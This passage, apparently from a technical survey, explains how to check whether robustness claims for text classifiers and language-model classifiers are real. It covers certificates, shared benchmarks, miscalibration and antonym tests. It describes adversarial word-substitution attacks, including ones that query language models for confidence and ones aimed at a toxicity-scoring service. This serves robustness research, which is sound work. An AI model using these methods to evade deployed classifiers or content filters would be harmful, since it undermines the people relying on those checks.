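BERT is the largest model in any of these experiments. A voting method could in principle certify a large language model used as a classifier, since it needs only the model's outputs. But at SAFER's setting, certifying each text would require 5,000 calls to the model.

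### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers only a stated set of changes, which may not match people's judgments about which changes preserve meaning. Jia and colleagues allow each word to be replaced by any of its eight nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, provided the neighbour is close enough and plausible in the sentence according to a language model. The certificate therefore doesn't cover a perfect synonym that ranks ninth.

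The set can also include changes that reverse the meaning. Replacing one letter turns "The film is not good" into "The film is now good". A certificate for any single edit would prove that the classifier labels both sentences negative, which is wrong for the second. Certified accuracy counts this as a success because it compares every altered version with the original text's label.

Certified accuracies are comparable only when the synonym sets are the same. *SAFER* reports 79.74% for Jia and colleagues' method on IMDB, while Jia and colleagues' own paper reports 74.2%, and the two papers define synonyms differently. The causal-intervention method, which votes over copies with Gaussian noise, has a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB. Its paper reports that this is 7.2% better than the next best method in a comparison that included SAFER, but SAFER's own paper reports 87.35% on the same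 dataset.

When a classifier is in use, the correct label of a new text is unknown, so a certificate can prove only that the predicted label won't change within the set. A classifier that labelled every review favourable would be certified on every review, even those it mislabelled.

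## Checking whether a robustness score or gain is real

Without a certificate, a claim that a classifier is robust depends on failed attacks or on a score such as IGSG's. But an attack can fail because it is weak, and training can lower a score without making any label harder to flip. A new score or defence therefore needs to pass several checks before its results are good evidence of robustness.

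### Does the score rank classifiers correctly?

An attack-free score is useful if classifiers with better scores also resist attacks better. Testing this requires many independently trained classifiers that differ in random seed, architecture and training method. The tester computes each one's score, measures its adversarial accuracy under the same attack, and compares the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation:

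$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose four classifiers have scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, where lower should mean more robust, and adversarial accuracies of 60%, 50%, 55% and 30%. Only the middle two are in the wrong order, so five of the six pairs agree and Kendall's $\tau$ is $(5 - 1)/6$, or 0.67. But four classifiers are too few to rely on. For a score unrelated to robustness, $\tau$ still has a standard deviation of about 0.25 with ten classifiers and 0.13 with 30.

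A high $\tau$ can also come from easy comparisons. Suppose a score is tested on six classifiers, two from each of three training methods, and it ranks the methods correctly but reverses the two classifiers within each method. Twelve pairs agree and three disagree, so $\tau$ is 0.6, even though the score is wrong for every pair of classifiers trained the same way. The tester should therefore also report $\tau$ within each training method.

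In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind on 1,344 image classifiers that differed in eight training choices. They compared many measures with the robust generalization gap, which is the error under attack on test images minus the error under attack on training images. No measure was reliable in all settings. The size of the input gradient had an overall $\tau$ of −0.42. When only the training method varied, its $\tau$ averaged −0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.36, so in some settings the relationship disappeared or reversed. The loss on attacked training images correlated much more strongly with the gap, at −0.78, but computing it requires an attack.

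The minus sign means that models with larger gradients had smaller gaps. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) takes this as evidence that a lower gradient norm doesn't always improve robustness. But a model can have a small gap and low adversarial accuracy. A model with 40% adversarial accuracy on training images and 38% on test images has a smaller gap than one with 80% and 55%, but is less robust. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) found that penalising gradients on unaltered images works surprisingly well, although researchers commonly consider it much inferior to adversarial training.

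Other tests of measures that take little compute found similar instability. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) evaluated 24 measures meant to predict error on new data, and found that each one failed in some settings, which averages hid. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that some correlations had the opposite sign in one family of image networks. The attack's strength matters too. *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models* (2021) tested an attack-free indicator on 12 image models. At a suitable attack strength, the indicator explained 66% of the variation in accuracy under one attack and 44% under another. Very weak attacks hardly lower any model's accuracy and very strong ones lower every model's to near zero, so in both cases there is little difference between models to predict.

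Gradient scores can also overestimate robustness when the gradients are uninformative. One such score, CLEVER, uses gradients at many randomly perturbed copies of an image to estimate how large a change a classifier can withstand. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) showed that CLEVER overestimated robustness when a staircase function, which is flat except for sudden jumps, made the gradients useless. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that using logits and sampling many points avoids several forms of this problem, but acknowledges that layers without derivatives remain a concern.

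On text, a gradient-based score can also make a classifier look less robust than it is. SEM's lookup table gives synonyms the same code, so swapping them doesn't change the classifier's output, but a gradient taken after the table may still be large.

Even a score that passes these tests needs a second test once it becomes a training penalty, because training may lower the score without making the classifier more robust. The tester should train new classifiers with several penalty weights and seeds, then repeat the comparison among them. If the score falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as the weight rises but adversarial accuracy stays at 40%, the lower score does not reflect a gain in robustness. Zhou and colleagues report encouraging gains from IGSG's penalty, but on categorical data.

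### Does every method face the same attack?

Differences between attacks can be larger than differences between defences. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) found attack success rates between 30% and 78% on widely used classifiers, and the rates depended strongly on the attack. A fair comparison therefore uses the same substitution sets, similarity threshold, share of words the attacker may change and number of queries throughout.

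*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven defences on BERT under the same attack limits. Every attack had to keep a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 and could try at most 50 substitutes per word. It could change up to 30% of the words in an AG News item (about 13 words on average) and 10% in an IMDB review (about 20). The query limit was 50 times the number of words, so 2,200 for a 44-word news item. Defences that needed synonym lists took them from GloVe, while the attacks mainly used counter-fitted vectors.

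The table shows accuracy on unaltered text and under two attacks. RanMASK classifies copies of the text with randomly masked words, and FreeLB++ is FreeLB without a limit on the size of the shift.

| Training | AG News, unaltered | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB, unaltered | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial texts added to the data | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
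| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

This ranking is very different from the one in the defences' own papers. When Dong and colleagues compared ASCC with a ball around each word, ASCC scored 79.0% and the ball 20.1%. Here FreeLB, which also uses a ball, beats ASCC under both attacks on both datasets. FreeLB++ comes first in three of the four columns under attack. In the fourth, BERT-Attack on AG News, it is seventh of the eleven defences, behind plain FreeLB.

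Much of the change comes from the synonym lists. When the defenders could use the attacker's list on AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER, from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE, and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. All three still scored below FreeLB++.

FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' own method, and they chose its settings with this benchmark in mind. It takes 30 search steps per update on AG News, which requires about 30 times the computation of ordinary training. In a later comparison by Formento and colleagues on short film-review sentences, FreeLB++ barely improved on ordinary training under TextFooler (16.4% against 13.8%). A shared benchmark removes differences in attack settings, but its ranking applies only to the datasets and attacks it includes.

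A low query limit can make a robustness gain look larger than it is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested adversarial training on a model that ranks search results. The training appeared much more effective when the attack kept 8 candidate texts, tried 8 variants of each and stopped after 128 steps. The apparent benefit shrank when the attack used 16 candidates, 16 variants and 512 steps, which allowed up to 16 times as many trials.

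The test texts should be the same too. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated earlier attacks on Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity, using a different sample from the same dataset. PWWS's success rate was 11.6 points lower than in the original study, and TextFooler's was 4.9 points lower. Perspective may also have changed between the two studies.

### Distorted confidence and weakened gradients

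TextFooler and similar attacks choose words by how much each change lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, so they search almost at random when that confidence hardly moves. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can make a fragile classifier look robust.

A classifier converts its logits $l_c$ into probabilities with

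$$P(c) = \frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose the correct label's logit leads the other label's by 3, and a synonym cuts the lead to 2.5. At $T = 1$, the probability falls from 0.953 to 0.924, so the attack registers progress. At $T = 0.05$, the leads become 60 and 50, and a computer rounds both probabilities to 1. The synonym appears to have no effect. Yet the temperature never changes which logit is larger, so exactly the same texts fool the classifier.

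The test for this illusion is simple:

1. Find the temperature at which the classifier's probabilities best fit the correct labels of some unaltered validation texts.
2. Attack the classifier at that temperature.
3. Give the resulting texts to the original, unmodified classifier and measure its accuracy.

Raina and colleagues applied the test to DeBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on the same kind of short film-review sentences. DDi-AT is a form of adversarial training with "normalised" gradients, meaning that training rescales them to a fixed size. This rescaling turned out to make models extremely confident.

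| Model | Average confidence | TextFooler | TextFooler, temperature corrected | PWWS | PWWS, temperature corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 17.8% | – | 20.4% | – |
| Ordinary, with a low temperature added | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, normalised | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| ASCC, normalised | 99.97% | 54.3% | 15.1% | 64.0% | 23.5% |

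The second row is the clearest case because its model assigns the same labels as the ordinary one, yet its accuracy under TextFooler appears three times as high until the temperature is corrected. The normalised models and DDi-AT also lose nearly all of their apparent advantage after the same correction.

Extremely low confidence also interferes with attacks, and fitting the temperature to the labels doesn't always fix that. For an underconfident version of the model, accuracy under the character-level attack DeepWordBug was 32.2% before fitting and 31.5% after. Raina and colleagues then searched for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage, which lowered accuracy to 22.0%, close to the ordinary model's 20.1%. This search takes longer because it runs the attack repeatedly, so they recommend fitting the temperature to the labels as a minimum.

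Training with a high temperature can also produce a real gain in robustness. A model trained at $T = 200$ has to push its logits much further apart to fit the labels. With the temperature corrected before the test, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, while accuracy on unaltered text fell by one percentage point.

Majority votes cause a similar problem. On AG News, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 78.6% when Li and colleagues gave the attack access to vote shares, but 31.8% when they averaged the logits of the copies. Most votes are nearly unanimous, so replacing a single word rarely changes the shares. Li and colleagues recommend averaging logits when comparing defences. SAFER's certificates are unaffected because they don't depend on an attack.

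Changing the temperature also changes a gradient score without changing any predicted label, because it rescales the logits and their gradients. Dividing the logit gradient by the gap between the correct label's logit and the highest other logit removes this effect, because temperature scales both by the same factor.

Gradients can be uninformative for other reasons. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes metrics that take little compute and measure how far a network masks its gradients. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists patterns that should hold if gradients are useful. For example, gradient attacks should beat attacks without gradients, more steps or a larger budget should increase success, and an unlimited attack should always succeed. In text, an attacker who may replace every word with any other word can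 submit a text from another class, so a success rate below 100% points to a fault in the search. A gradient attack that succeeds less often than TextFooler is a less certain sign of uninformative gradients, because HotFlip's linear estimate can be poor even when the gradients are sound.

### Attacks that training didn't prepare for

TextFooler doesn't use gradients, so it can expose a classifier whose gradients are misleading. Jin and colleagues used it to reduce a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB to 0% by changing only 3.5% of the words. But it uses the classifier's confidence scores, so a full test also needs an attack that uses only the predicted label. Such an attack usually starts with a heavily altered text that the classifier mislabels, then restores as much of the original wording as it can while keeping the text mislabeled. Distorted confidence scores don't affect this kind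 of attack, but it typically needs many queries. Newer versions such as *LBA* (2026) are designed to work with few queries.

At least one test attack should also differ from the attack used in training, because results on the training attack alone can greatly overstate the protection. When Raina and colleagues added DeepWordBug's altered texts to the training data, accuracy rose by 17.3 points under DeepWordBug, but only by 4.5 points under TextFooler, 5.7 under PWWS and 3.4 under BAE.

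Reusing texts that fooled another model isn't enough to test robustness, as the A2T results showed. Raina and colleagues saw the same with DDi-AT, whose accuracy fell less on texts made for the ordinary model than under attacks with the corrected temperature. If the attack is allowed very few substitutions, the tester can try every altered version, as Huang and colleagues did. A 45-word text with ten substitutes per word has 99,000 versions with two changes, so testing them all is practical for a sample of texts.

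### Does the label change when the meaning does?

A classifier that ignores its input resists every attack. Accuracy on unaltered text rules out this extreme case, but a classifier can still be too insensitive to individual words. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, distinguish fickle adversarial examples, where the prediction changes although the correct label doesn't, from obstinate ones, where the correct label changes but the prediction doesn't. In one obstinate example, a BERT model judged "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" to be a duplicate of a similar question, and still did so with 97.6% confidence after "sameness" replaced "difference".

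They tested both kinds of attack on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, like SNLI. The synonym attack could change any number of words, while the antonym attack could change only one. Lower attack success rates are better. Their own method, called balanced training here, trains the model to keep a text's representation close to that of its synonym version and far from that of its antonym version.

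| Model | Training | Accuracy, unaltered text | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| | A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| | SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| | Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| | A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| | SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| | Balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

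SAFER has the best results against synonyms and the worst against antonyms, which is hard to tell from accuracy on unaltered text. A2T does better than ordinary training against synonyms and about the same against antonyms, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

The choice of synonyms may explain part of the trade-off. Chen and colleagues built the substitution sets from GloVe neighbours, which often include antonyms, so SAFER may have learned to ignore some of the swaps that the antonym attack makes. Repeating the experiment with counter-fitted vectors would show how much of the trade-off remains.

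Antonym swaps don't always change the correct label either. For example, "The weather is bad, we should go out and have fun" still implies that "we should have some outdoor activities". Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out pairs whose label was unlikely to change after an antonym swap, but people should still confirm the new labels in a final test. A language model could check them first, as in *LBA*, which uses GPT-4o to assess whether altered texts that BERT misclassified kept their meaning.

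### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They compare an ordinary sentiment classifier to one trained with a gradient penalty. For the rank correlation, suppose the tester trained 30 classifiers of each kind and reversed the sign of the score, so that a positive $\tau$ means the score works.

| Check | Ordinary | Penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient score (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.15 |
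| Rank correlation of score and adversarial accuracy | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy on unaltered reviews | 92% | 91% |
| Accuracy under TextFooler, fixed limits | 35% | 60% |
| The same, temperature corrected | 35% | 58% |
| Accuracy under a label-only attack | 38% | 61% |
| Accuracy under an attack with unfamiliar synonyms | 33% | 52% |
| Accuracy after antonym swaps that people confirmed | 80% | 48% |

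The penalised classifier fails the last check, although it looks much more robust by its gradient score and in all four attack rows. It gains 25 points under TextFooler but loses 32 points when the meaning changes. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews stays high because most reviews contain several clues to their sentiment, so ignoring one word rarely matters there.

The table also doesn't show which classifier does better on both tests together. The ordinary classifier handles both TextFooler and the antonym swap correctly on somewhere between 15% and 35% of the reviews, and the penalised one on somewhere between 8% and 48%. Counting the reviews on which each classifier passes both tests would settle the question. If the substitution sets contain antonyms, the next step is to remove them and train again. If they don't, the penalty weight is probably too high.

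### Language models used as classifiers

A large language model can classify text without training on the task. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the model receives an instruction and the text, answers in ordinary words, and a program maps the answer to a label. The instruction is therefore part of the classifier, so a robustness score measured with one wording may not hold for another. The tester also has to decide how to count an answer that matches no label, such as "mixed", because counting it as an error makes the attack look stronger.

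Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights. For an open model, a gradient score can use the difference between the logits of the words "positive" and "negative" as the output, with the instruction held fixed. But a model with 8 billion parameters is about 74 times the size of BERT, so 40 gradient computations on it take about as much work as 3,000 on BERT, not counting the instruction's tokens.

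Many commercial models return only text, which rules out both gradient scores and attacks that need probabilities. *Confidence Elicitation* instead asks the model how confident it is. For news items and film reviews, the attack requests 20 guesses, then asks for a confidence level for each, from "Highest" to "Lowest", and combines the answers into an approximate probability. It randomly selects up to five words, tries counter-fitted synonyms for each, and keeps those that lower this probability. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, it succeeded more often than SSPAttack, the best earlier label-only method, and needed fewer queries. A model that always answered "Highest" would give the attack no useful signal, much like the overconfident classifiers above, so a robustness check still needs a label-only attack as a control.

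The number of queries required limits how thorough such tests can be. In the 2026 repeat, TextFooler needed an average of 429 queries per text against Perspective and succeeded 91.7% of the time. A restricted version needed 567 and succeeded 80.8% of the time. At 429 queries each, testing 1,000 texts with five different instructions would take more than two million calls. Certification also requires many calls. *CluCERT* (2025) tries to reduce the number by choosing synonyms with WordNet and embedding similarity instead of asking a language model for them.

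Recent evaluations still find language models vulnerable to word changes. *CluCERT* gives an example of a single synonym flipping a model's sentiment label. *Q-FAKER* (2025) generated 1,000 adversarial texts without querying the target model and reports high success rates on LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B, although these texts weren't limited to synonym swaps. *SEP-Attack* (2026) extends word attacks prepared on other models to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5.

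Attack success rates can be misleading when comparing the language models with BERT, because the language models often start from lower accuracy. In *SEP-Attack*, Llama-3-8B classified 81.6% of unaltered AG News items correctly and Mistral-7B 75.0%, compared with 94.5% for the trained BERT model in the common benchmark. If an attack flipped 20% of Llama's correct answers and 31% of BERT's, Llama would look more robust by success rate, but both would have an adversarial accuracy of about 65%.

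All of these models are small or old by 2026 standards, so the results don't show how the strongest current models would do. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites some evidence that larger models resist substitution attacks better. It also warns that tests with a fixed amount of computation and a few model sizes support only limited conclusions, because more computation for the attacker or defender could drastically change the success rate.
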